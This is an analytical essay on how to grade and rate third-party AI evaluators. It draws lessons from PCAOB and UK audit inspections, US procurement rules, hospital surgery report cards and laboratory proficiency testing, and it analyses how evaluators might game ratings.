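Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer a precedent for matching evaluators to jobs. The paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about who should build a test: government institutes, outside organisations or AI developers. Some of its criteria concern the risk, namely the expertise needed, whether the information is classified, how urgent the test is, and whether the organisation has good incentives to prevent the harm. The others concern the method, namely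 how much access to the model it needs, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily somebody else can verify the finished test. (The abstract counts nine criteria, though the numbered lists contain only eight.)

The decision-maker first identifies who can build the test, then asks which of them is most suitable, considering speed, efficiency and independence. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the decision-maker asks whether a public body would notice a test that didn't work, and how long that would take.

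The results differ even within biosecurity. One test examines whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. It needs deep access to the model and perhaps classified information, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes. Another measures how much a model helps people using unclassified information. For this test, they would fund several outside organisations and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. They would do the same for tests of hacking ability that need only ordinary access.

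This method sorts types of organisation and doesn't grade individual ones, and Thurnherr and colleagues say it isn't detailed enough to make every decision. But a rater can borrow its structure. The first step acts as a set of minimums, because good writing can't make up for lacking a security clearance. The second step allows trade-offs only where they make sense. For example, a conflict of interest matters less when outsiders can easily check the work. An ordinary weighted average can't do this, because it trades one criterion for another at the same rate on every job. Before comparing P and Q for a company audit, the rater should check that both have people who can interpret internal records.

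Grading each specialty separately leaves less evidence for each grade. An evaluator with 12 assessments split evenly across three specialties has only four in each. The rater could use all 12 to grade qualities that probably carry over from one specialty to another, such as clear reasoning and careful handling of secrets, and grade methods and track record separately for each specialty.

A specialist without a grade for company audits could still contribute to an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to hire subcontractors for subjects such as biology but take responsibility for the whole audit. They also warn that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. The rater should therefore record who did what and credit each firm only for its own part.

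### Newcomers

The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.305 Proposal evaluation* (2026) bars officials from rating bidders with no track record favourably or unfavourably on past performance.

Averaging the criteria is difficult when some scores are missing. Suppose a new evaluator scores 80 for reasoning and 80 for methods, but has no record and no feedback. Its average is 40 if the rater enters zeros for the missing scores, 65 if it enters 50s, and 80 if it leaves them out. The newcomer would finish behind both P and Q under the first two rules and ahead of both under the third. None of these rules is neutral, so the rater should print "no record yet" and not calculate a total.

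Buyers may still treat a missing grade as a bad one. In a bid dispute reproduced on the contracting site Wifcon, an agency excluded a company called Xtreme solely because its past performance rating was neutral, even though Xtreme had offered the lowest price and had a higher overall rating than one of the bidders it kept. The decision called the exclusion improper. A law that reserved AI audits for evaluators with a "strong" record would exclude newcomers in much the same way.

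A newcomer can quickly produce some evidence by taking a test with planted flaws or by working as a subcontractor. The rater can also consider what the newcomer's staff did elsewhere, as the procurement rules recommend for key personnel and predecessor companies. Staff history is weaker evidence, because someone who did well on a large team with good software may do worse without them.

### How fast should old evidence lose weight?

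Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies use reviews of a contractor's work for three years after the work ends, or six for construction. A fixed cut-off is simple, but a review counts fully one day and not at all the next. The alternative is to reduce its weight gradually:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of one year, a two-year-old result counts a quarter as much as a new one. Suppose an evaluator found nine of ten planted flaws two years ago and five of ten this year. Its plain average is 70%, but its weighted average is (0.25 × 90 + 1 × 50) / 1.25 = 58%, which is probably a better guide to its current work. But the 20 weighted results carry only about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones.

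A half-life of about a year seems reasonable for evidence of technical skill, given how quickly models change, though nobody has tested the figure. Evidence about honesty should count for longer, since an evaluator that hid a conflict of interest three years ago hasn't become trustworthy just because models have improved. Some changes should trigger an immediate review, however recent the evidence is. Brundage and colleagues want an AI system's certificate downgraded automatically after a material change, and the rater could similarly flag an evaluator's grade when most of a specialist team leaves.

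People often discover an evaluator's missed flaws too late to learn much about its present staff, so recent tests with planted flaws are better evidence of its current skill.

### What to publish, and how evaluators can object

For each specialty, the rater should publish the band for each criterion, the number and dates of the assessments behind it, the assurance levels at which the evaluator worked, and a page or two explaining the grade. The rater would report that P found four of ten planted flaws, so that readers know what "serious concerns" means. The rater should also disclose its own ties to evaluators and developers, and keep old grades online. American agencies keep interim reviews of contractors available alongside the final one so that later buyers can see the whole history.

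The evaluator should see the draft before publication and have time to correct it. American contractors get 14 days to comment on a review. When the government introduced this limit in 2014, almost everyone who responded to the proposal complained about it, according to the Federal Register, partly because the existing rules gave contractors at least 30 days. Agencies still add later comments to the record. Thirty days seems fairer for a small evaluator, whose only expert on a disputed test may be busy with another client.

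The rater should publish the evaluator's reply next to the grade, after removing any client secrets. Appeals should go to people who had no part in the original decision and can see the confidential evidence. They could change a grade because of a factual error, a broken procedure or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The grade should stay public during the appeal, marked "under appeal", because hiding it would give every evaluator with a bad grade a reason to appeal.

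### Should grades decide who may do mandated audits?

If the grades have no consequences, a developer that must have an audit can hire the weakest evaluator the law allows. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation, which would keep unaccredited evaluators from leading the deeper audits. A regulator could go further and require a minimum grade.

But when a grade has consequences, mistakes in it do more harm, both to the evaluator and to the people who work there. Ofsted decided to scrap its single-word judgements after Ruth Perry, a head teacher, took her own life following an inspection that downgraded her school. According to the BBC's *What is Ofsted and how will the new school ratings work?*, critics including Perry's sister said that the replacement had "failed to learn the lessons". So removing the overall grade may not remove much of the pressure. Many AI evaluators are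 also so small that a bad grade would reflect on a few identifiable people.

England has also softened the consequences of low grades. Two "requires improvement" judgements could previously lead the government to change a school's management. The Department for Education (2024) decided it was better and less disruptive to offer such schools help from a high-performing school.

Another option is to act only on serious failures. Drafts of the 2026 American defence law would have replaced subjective contractor ratings with a focus on significant negative events, but Congress dropped this from the final version, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A list of serious failures would be easier to defend on appeal than a grade, but it wouldn't help anyone distinguish an evaluator that finds 60% of flaws from one that finds 90%.

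A cautious regulator could publish grades for a year or two before attaching any consequences. It could then bar an evaluator from leading mandated audits in a specialty if the evaluator fell below the minimum for record twice in a row. With ten planted flaws per test and a minimum of 50%, an evaluator that really finds 60% of flaws would lose its eligibility by bad luck less than 3% of the time. But one that really finds only 40% would keep it about 60% of the time, so the regulator should use more than ten flaws if it can. Under this rule, P could keep leading audits after its first bad result, but a second evaluator should repeat part of its work until the next test.

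## What happened when financial auditors were inspected and graded?

Regulators have inspected financial auditors and published the results for more than twenty years, making auditing the longest trial of rating people who check others' work. In the United States, the inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which some people want to copy for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers, not the audit firms, pay the fee that funds the board.

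### How the American board inspects an audit

The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. In 2025 its staff inspected 143 firms and looked at parts of 780 audits, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) is a typical report on a large firm. Inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They picked 12 at random and 48 because they thought the risk of a serious error was high. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics, such as work that the firm had sent to offshore centres. Inspectors read only part of each audit's file, usually a difficult area such as revenue.

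The inspectors then asked whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If not, they recorded a "Part I.A deficiency", the most serious ordinary finding. In one audit, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that parts of the client's business used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. Inspectors don't have direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

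The board publishes a report on each firm that describes every Part I.A deficiency but leaves out the client's name. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time. In September 2026, the board published previously secret parts of two older reports because the problems in them hadn't been fixed in time (PCAOB, 2026). A rater of AI evaluators could copy this rule, since it gives firms a strong reason to fix problems. But anyone choosing an auditor during those 12 months can't see what may be the most useful part of the report.

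### The latest deficiency rates

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency has become the usual way to compare firms. Across all inspected firms, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to the PCAOB. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms. The first four are the "Big Four", whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market.

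| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Even 64 audits per firm aren't enough to rank the Big Four. If the audits were a random sample, Deloitte's three deficient audits would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for its deficiency rate, and KPMG's eight would give about 7% to 23%. The gap between the best and worst of the four could easily be due to chance. BDO's interval is about 20% to 53%, so it looks different from Deloitte. The data would support two bands, perhaps three, which is about what the previous section suggested for AI evaluators based on much less evidence.

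An audit can also be deficient without having missed an error. By the table above, about 39 of the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025 were deficient, but the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 led a company to restate (publicly correct) its accounts. The center represents the audit industry and wants the findings to look mild, but the number is still informative. It suggests that the best-known grade in auditing mostly measures how thoroughly firms work and only slightly measures what they miss.

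### Why inspectors choose risky audits

Choosing risky audits makes sense if the aim is to find bad work. Suppose 20% of a firm's risky audits and 5% of its ordinary ones are deficient. Inspecting 64 risky audits would find about 13 deficient ones, while inspecting 64 ordinary audits would find about three. Investors probably also have the most to lose in the risky audits.

But it makes firms hard to compare. Suppose two firms have those rates. If inspectors review 48 risky and 16 ordinary audits at the first firm, they should find about 16% deficient. If the second firm has safer clients and inspectors review 24 risky and 40 ordinary audits there, they should find about 11% deficient. The second firm would look better even though its audits were no better. The board warns in its Deloitte report that results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms", but it now publishes the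 reports on the six largest firms on the same day, which encourages readers to compare them.

Over the three years to 2025, 21 of Deloitte's 138 risk-based selections were deficient (15%), compared with three of its 45 other selections (7%). This suggests that risk-based selection raises the deficiency rate, as expected, but the difference could still be due to chance.

Random selections would be a fair basis for comparing firms if they were reported separately, but there are too few of them. None of Deloitte's 12 randomly selected audits in 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency, which is compatible with a true deficiency rate anywhere from zero to about 24%. A rater who wants both to catch bad work and to compare firms needs two samples, each big enough for its purpose.

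### Did auditors improve, or did the board relax?

The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Some of this movement probably comes from changes in what inspectors looked for and how strictly they judged it, since the quality of the work is unlikely to have worsened and then improved so much in so few years.

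George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the board, is suspicious of the latest fall in particular. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that luck alone would produce the Big Four's improvement about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14–17%, not 8%. The reports also came out more than four months later than the year before, on dates up to nine weeks apart. Firms can ask the board to change a draft report and then ask the SEC to review the final one, so one explanation is that somebody removed findings along the way, though Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

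The improvement could also have innocent explanations. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Firms with less political power improved too. According to Jha, American firms that audit 100 or fewer listed companies and don't belong to the global networks went from 53% to 32%. A favour to the Big Four wouldn't explain that, although more lenient inspections for everyone would. Foreign members of the global networks got slightly worse, from 24% to 26%, which fits neither explanation very well.

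The suspicion is hard to dismiss because the board has been under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate took that part out. The SEC then replaced every member but one. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations often do this, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets the SEC remove members without showing cause.

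The board's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, and its chair's pay was cut by 52% (Thomson Reuters, 2026, *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further budget cut for 2027. In August the board announced that it would close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board also completed fewer cases against auditors after its previous chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counted 28 that year before the chair left and five afterward.

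King & Spalding, a law firm that defends auditors, tells clients in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) that there has "never been a better time" to contest a finding. The legal test hasn't changed, and SEC staff call it a high hurdle. But King & Spalding infers from one altered report that an audit firm has recently won. It also suggests that firms that win ask the SEC to delete even the mark showing that something was removed, which would leave readers unable to tell that a finding had existed.

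Conflicts of interest add to the doubt. The board's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, the firm that improved the most. Kramer doesn't accuse them of anything but wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY. Any rater of AI evaluators will face the same problem because it has to hire from a small field.

The 2025 rates may be right, but outsiders can't tell. A rater could prevent much of this doubt by publishing, for each evaluator, how many draft findings it changed, at whose request and for what kind of reason. It could also have people who don't know the original grades regrade a few old files each year. If they are consistently harsher or more lenient than the first graders, the standard has changed.

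The board plans to change its method anyway. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argued in June 2026 that good audits come from good systems, so inspectors should mainly examine a firm's quality control and use individual files to check that it works. Today they judge the system mainly from a "non-statistical sample" of audits and do little direct testing of it. The argument is reasonable, and the approach would suit AI evaluators with too few assessments to sample. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret for at least a year. The chair promises that the new reports won't be less transparent, which will be difficult if the main findings are about quality control.

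### Britain's four grades

The UK's Financial Reporting Council comes closer to grading. It reviews a sample of each large firm's audits, chosen partly by risk, and places each audit in one of four categories: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. These categories distinguish minor problems from severe ones, while the American rate only reflects whether audits had a serious deficiency.

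The council has usually combined the top two grades in its public summaries. In 2018, for example, it announced that half of the KPMG audits it had reviewed at companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, needed more than limited improvements, up from 35% a year earlier. It had also set firms a target of getting 90% of such audits into the top two grades.

Combining grades makes the headline simple, but it gives firms the most incentive to dispute grades at one boundary. A firm's headline result improves a lot if it persuades the reviewer that a borderline audit needs only limited improvements, but doesn't change if the firm turns an acceptable audit into a good one or a terrible audit into a poor one. Publishing the counts for all four grades would reduce that incentive.

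The council has also warned that, with samples this small, a change from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean that a firm's audits have got better or worse. Small samples also make it hard to judge a firm against a 90% target. If a firm had 20 audits reviewed and each had a 90% chance of reaching the top two grades, the firm would still miss the target about a third of the time.

### Do inspections improve audits?

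Falling deficiency rates can't establish that audits have improved, since firms may simply be learning what inspectors look for. Researchers have therefore looked at what auditors do after inspections.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom couldn't be inspected because their countries refused to let the board's inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls more often. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it less likely that existing differences between the countries explain the results.

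DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied American audits in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* An internal control audit covers a company's procedures for keeping its accounts accurate. They compared each audit firm with itself over time and with other firms in the same year. After inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm gave failing opinions on more clients' controls. At least some of the extra failures were deserved rather than overcautious, because the firms also gave more failing opinions to clients whose accounts did contain errors. Audit fees rose as well, which suggests that the firms were doing more work.

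Inspection can also work by driving bad firms out. DeFond and Lennox's earlier paper, *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies between 2001 and 2008, the years around the law that created the board. Those who left were worse on average than the small auditors who stayed, and their former clients became more likely to be warned by the next auditor that they might not survive. The law also changed many other things, so these results can't be attributed to inspection alone. AI has so few specialist evaluators that it could hardly withstand similar exits.

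There is some evidence that inspection findings identify bad audits. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared 15 academic measures of audit quality with confidential results for individual audits, from both the board's inspections and the firms' own internal reviews. Only three measures were clearly related to both kinds of result: whether the client later restated its accounts, whether its profits were at or just above zero, and the audit fee. The link with restatements means that a deficient file is a sign, though an imperfect one, of accounts that later prove wrong. The other 12 measures are a reason to be wary of grading evaluators on whatever is easy to measure. Aobdia also found that the risk factors used to choose audits for inspection didn't always predict which ones were deficient, so audits selected as risky may differ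 less from the rest than inspectors intend.

Clients may not use the inspection findings much. Before 2003, American audit firms reviewed each other, and the reviewer gave an overall verdict. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that clients had responded to those verdicts when choosing auditors but showed no sign of responding to the board's reports, which give no overall verdict and withhold the quality control criticisms. Inspectors with legal powers are surely more independent than a rival firm, but if clients can't judge an auditor from the inspectors' report, the market won't reward good auditors, and any improvement has to come from fear of the regulator.

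### The fight over audit quality indicators

The board has also tried to give investors numbers that don't depend on inspectors. In 2015 it published a discussion paper with 28 possible "audit quality indicators", but no rule followed for nine years. The indicators covered auditors, how they do audits and the results, and included partners' workloads, hours of training and the number of restatements.

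In November 2024 the board adopted a shorter list of eight metrics. Firms that audit larger listed companies would have had to publish figures such as partners' and managers' share of the work, their workloads, the team's experience, staff turnover, and how often clients restated their accounts. Some figures would have covered the whole firm and others a single audit.

Supporters wanted to give investors more information for their annual vote on a company's auditor, since investors know almost nothing about the audit team. Investors could reasonably worry about an overworked partner with an inexperienced team, but only the firm has the data. Opponents in the industry replied that the numbers would be misleading without context. For example, a partner may spend many hours on an audit because it is going well, with close supervision, or because it is going badly. Opponents also expected the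 cost to fall hardest on smaller firms, some of which might stop auditing listed companies. The Center for Audit Quality still argues that the metrics need context, citing its own survey in which 80% of institutional investors agreed that metrics without enough context are inadequate for judging a firm.

The rule never took effect. It needed the SEC's approval, and the board withdrew it in February 2025, after the change of administration. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* criticises the rushed adoption and the withdrawal "without explanation" less than three months later. In 2026 the PCAOB also narrowed the requirements for metrics that firms choose to publish about themselves, and dropped a requirement for an outside check on firms' quality control.

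Both sides made reasonable arguments about the metrics, but nobody will now learn who was right, because no firm had to publish them. The board could have first tried the eight metrics on a few volunteer firms and checked whether they predicted restatements or deficiencies. A rater of AI evaluators should test measures such as staff experience or testing hours this way early on, before making them part of a grade. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the board was still asking the public whether it should formally define audit quality more than twenty years after its inspections began.

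### KPMG and the secret list

The board doesn't tell firms far in advance which audits it will inspect, so that they can't fix the files first. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at KPMG got the list. The firm had been doing badly in inspections and hired staff from the board. One of them brought confidential plans, and a board employee who hoped for a job at KPMG later leaked more.

KPMG staff then went back over some of the audits on the list and revised the files, although the firm had already signed its opinions. The scheme came out in early 2017, when a partner reported being told that one of her audits would be inspected. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

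Investors already had the audit opinions when the firm improved its files, so the changes could not have made the original opinions any better supported. They could only have made the firm's deficiency rate look better. This is a good reason to investigate a sudden improvement by one firm before praising it. The case also shows that confidential information about inspections becomes more valuable as the consequences of the grade grow, and that the people who have this information are the ones firms most want to hire.

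### How far the precedent reaches AI

Financial auditors follow detailed rules. Accounting standards set out when a company may count a sale as revenue, auditing standards cover how to test it, and an inspector can cite the paragraph that the auditor broke. AI evaluation has no equivalent. An inspector who thinks an evaluator spent too little effort bringing out a model's abilities may have only a professional opinion to rely on, and the evaluator may reasonably disagree. Inspections of AI evaluators would therefore produce more disputes, at least at first. Inspectors could start with failures that nobody would defend, such as testing the wrong version or leaving an alarming result out of the report.

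An AI evaluator might do only ten substantial assessments a year, far fewer than an audit firm, so its deficiency rate would be even less certain than a Big Four firm's. But a rater could read all ten instead of choosing between risky and random ones. The rater's selection would then no longer distort the comparison, although the evaluators would still have different clients.

Inspecting a file might not cost much less than a limited AI audit. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, or roughly $510,000 for each listed company's audit it inspected. That figure overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also paid for writing standards, punishing auditors and inspecting brokers' auditors. Still, the figure is within the $300,000–$600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the most limited kind of frontier AI audit, so a rater with a small budget should expect to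 inspect few files closely.

Auditing also has restatements, the public corrections a company must make when it finds a serious error in its old accounts. They let researchers like Aobdia check the inspectors' grades against something the inspectors don't control. An AI developer can fix a flaw in an update without disclosing it. The draft Great American AI Act would create a duty to report within seven days that a favourable finding no longer holds, and those reports would be a rough equivalent of restatements if they were public. Without something like them, a rater could run inspections for years and never find out whether the evaluators it graded highly were the ones that missed the least.

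PCAOB inspectors can't go back and count what was in a client's warehouse last December, so they have to judge auditors from the paperwork the auditors kept. A rater of AI evaluators can run the tests again if the developer keeps the old model and grants access to it. The rater can also plant flaws in a model far more easily than the PCAOB could plant a fraud in a listed company.

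## How could evaluators game their ratings, and what stops them?

KPMG's staff revised old audit files because they knew inspectors would grade the files, and AI evaluators will face a similar temptation once ratings affect who gets hired. A few may cheat, but more will probably do something milder, such as spending an extra week on the parts of a job that the rater looks at. A rating can also mislead when everyone is honest, and the remedy depends on the cause.

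### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

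The regressional form comes from luck. An evaluator's score on a test is:

score = true skill + error

Choosing the top scorers therefore also means choosing the luckiest ones. Suppose evaluators' true detection rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each evaluator takes a test with ten planted flaws. If one finds nine, the best guess at its true rate is about 75%, not 90%. If it finds 36 of 40 on a longer test, the best guess rises to about 84%. Lengthening the test reduces the problem, but as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, no inexact measure can avoid it completely.

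In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Among evaluators that spend 50 to 200 hours on a job, those that spend longer probably find more flaws. But if the rater rewards hours, some evaluator will spend 1,000, and it may use most of the extra time to repeat tests that had already stopped finding new flaws.

The causal form arises when the rater's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Perhaps the evaluators that state when their findings expire also tend to find more flaws, because careful people do both. If the rater gives everyone a template with an expiry section, every report will have one, and it will no longer identify the careful evaluators. (The template may still be worth having for the sake of readers.)

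Gaming usually means the adversarial form, in which someone whose goals differ from the rater's exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An evaluator that earns credit for each finding could similarly report one flaw as five separate findings.

More data reduces the effect of luck but does little to stop an evaluator from splitting its findings. The damage also depends on how much a trick can add to the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the extreme values of the gap between measure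 and goal, and that more frequent very large gaps favour the strong form. The top evaluators will still mostly be good if padding a report can add only two points out of 100, but if listing hundreds of trivial flaws can add 50, the top places may go to whoever is best at listing them. A rater should therefore cap what any one item can contribute to a grade.

### Reports written to the rubric

An evaluator with a copy of the rubric can ask an AI system to add a paragraph on rival explanations, a confidence level and a list of results that would change the conclusion. This takes minutes, and the additions may have nothing to do with how the evaluator reached its conclusion. When people had to write reports themselves, a detailed one was at least a sign that somebody had spent time on it.

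A rater can catch unsupported claims by tracing a random sample of a report's claims back to the evidence. Suppose a report makes 200 factual claims, ten of them unsupported. A rater who checks 20 at random has about a 66% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If the evaluator does this in three reports and the rater checks each the same way, the chance of catching at least one unsupported claim rises to about 96%. The rater should also check every claim that the conclusion depends on, because an evaluator can dilute a random sample by adding true but trivial statements. If the report dismisses a rival explanation, the rater can ask which test ruled it out and when the evaluator ran it.

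Checking 20 claims at an hour each takes half a working week, and the grader needs access to confidential files. An AI system could check all 200 claims much more cheaply. But evaluators could run a similar checker on their drafts and fix only what it flags, so a person should still trace some of the claims.

### Padded methods

If raters count tests, evaluators will run a lot of them. An evaluator could run dozens of easy public benchmarks in an afternoon and report thousands of questions, while doing very little of the slow work of trying to make the model misbehave.

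Re-performance is the natural check, but padding can weaken it too. Suppose an evaluator reports 100 tests, of which 90 are easy filler and ten are difficult. If the rater repeats ten tests at random, there is about a 33% chance that all ten are filler, and the evaluator will pass even if it botched every difficult test. The rater should instead choose at random from the tests whose results, if different, would change the conclusion, so that adding filler doesn't help the evaluator pass.

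Repeating work takes a lot of staff time, which the evaluator may resent. An American panel on DNA laboratories considered a less demanding version, which Peterson and Gaensslen (2001) describe in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*. An outside expert would review the complete file of a randomly chosen old case, and repeat the laboratory work only if something in the file raised doubts. The laboratory must have kept the sample for this to work, and more than 90% of the laboratories surveyed said they kept samples in some form.

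### Trivial findings and false alarms

If the rater counts findings, an evaluator can report every awkward answer as a deficiency, or report the same weakness once for each language it appears in. The panel that judges whether findings are material can deal with most of this by also grading their severity and counting flaws that share a cause as one finding.

Charging for false alarms discourages speculative reports. Suppose a serious flaw earns v points, a false alarm costs c points, and the evaluator thinks there is a probability p that the flaw is real. Reporting it is worthwhile if:

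p × v > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (v + c)

If an evaluator earns ten points for finding a serious flaw and loses ten for a false alarm, it expects to gain only from reporting flaws it thinks are more likely real than not. Reducing the penalty to 2.5 points means it expects to gain from reporting any flaw it thinks has more than a 20% chance of being real.

A high penalty can therefore be dangerous. Most people would want to hear about a 20% chance that a model helps with biological weapons, but an evaluator facing the ten-point penalty would score better by not reporting it. The rater could let evaluators label a finding as a suspicion, which would not change their score unless they later confirmed it. Some would then label everything a suspicion, giving the developer more reports to read, but that is a smaller problem than evaluators withholding findings.

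### Choosing convenient clients: the hospital report cards

An evaluator can also improve its record by choosing its clients. It will want careless developers if its grade depends on how many flaws it finds, or simple systems, which have fewer flaws to miss, if its grade depends on how many it misses. The rater can reduce this problem by adjusting for the type of system, but the evaluator usually knows more about a prospective client than the rater does.

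Heart surgeons had the same advantage over the people who graded them. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see things that aren't in the data.

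In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects by comparing changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They used insurance records from 1987 to 1994 for about 970,000 elderly bypass patients and 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients. Surgeons can turn down a bypass patient because the operation is usually planned. But they have little influence over who has a heart attack, so the heart attack group shows what happened to everyone who might have needed the operation.

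After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Their illness, measured by hospital spending or days in hospital during the previous year, was 3.7–5.3% lower. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. Their chance of having a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13%, but all the extra operations went to the healthier patients among them. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

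The published measure improved. Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point, and earlier researchers had treated similar results as evidence of better surgery. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 9%, and repeat heart attacks rose too. Deaths in this sicker group increased in one version of the analysis but not clearly in another. Hospital spending on heart attack patients rose by 3–4%, though the rise was not statistically significant when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours. They concluded that the report cards had left patients worse off overall, so this is a fairly good example of Goodhart's law in its strong form.

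However, the data covered at most the first four years of the report cards, and Dranove and colleagues thought the long-run benefits could be large, as bad surgeons gave up the operation and others improved. The sickest heart attack patients also increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them.

Bad surgeons had a further reason to prefer healthy patients. If good and bad surgeons get similar results with easy cases, a bad surgeon who takes only them is hard to identify. A weak AI evaluator could hide the same way by testing only simple chatbots. Small samples make even good surgeons cautious, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, and AI evaluators have far smaller samples.

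Dranove and colleagues suggest grading hospitals on all patients with an illness instead of only those who had a particular operation. For AI, this means basing part of the grade on work that evaluators didn't choose, such as a shared set of planted flaws or a few jobs that the rater assigns. The rater could also ask each evaluator for a list of the jobs it turned down, with reasons. Assigned jobs cost money, and the rater should accept that small firms are sometimes too busy to take them. It should also assign work only within an evaluator's specialties, since a biosecurity team would do badly on a payroll system.

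### Special treatment of test samples: the medical laboratories

An evaluator that recognises a planted-flaw test can put its best people on it, work longer than usual or ask a friend at another firm what they found. Medical laboratories have done all three. American law requires these laboratories to take proficiency tests, usually with five samples three times a year, and the technicians normally know which samples are tests.

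Peterson and Gaensslen review a 1988 survey in which laboratories described how they improved their results. Some analysed the test sample several times, gave it to a chosen analyst, or waited until the equipment was working at its best. Another study found evidence of collusion among doctors' offices in one small area.

Researchers can measure the effect of special treatment by disguising test samples as ordinary patients' samples. In government trials of drug testing between 1973 and 1980, laboratories got 36–60% of the disguised samples right, but 100% of the open ones. Later studies found much smaller gaps. A chemists' association found that laboratories were 99.2% accurate on open samples in 1987 and 97% accurate on disguised ones in 1989, although the share of drugs they missed rose from 0.8% to 2.4%. In a US Army programme for HIV tests, laboratories got 99.6% of disguised samples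 right and 100% of open ones.

Special treatment doesn't explain the whole gap. When a doctor doesn't specify a method, a laboratory may use a cheaper and less sensitive one, and it would do this for real patients too. The average can also hide a few bad laboratories. In *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) found that six of 22 laboratories scored above the 80% pass mark on open samples and below it on disguised ones. They nonetheless judged most of the differences too small to matter to patients, and thought that an occasional disguised test might discourage special treatment.

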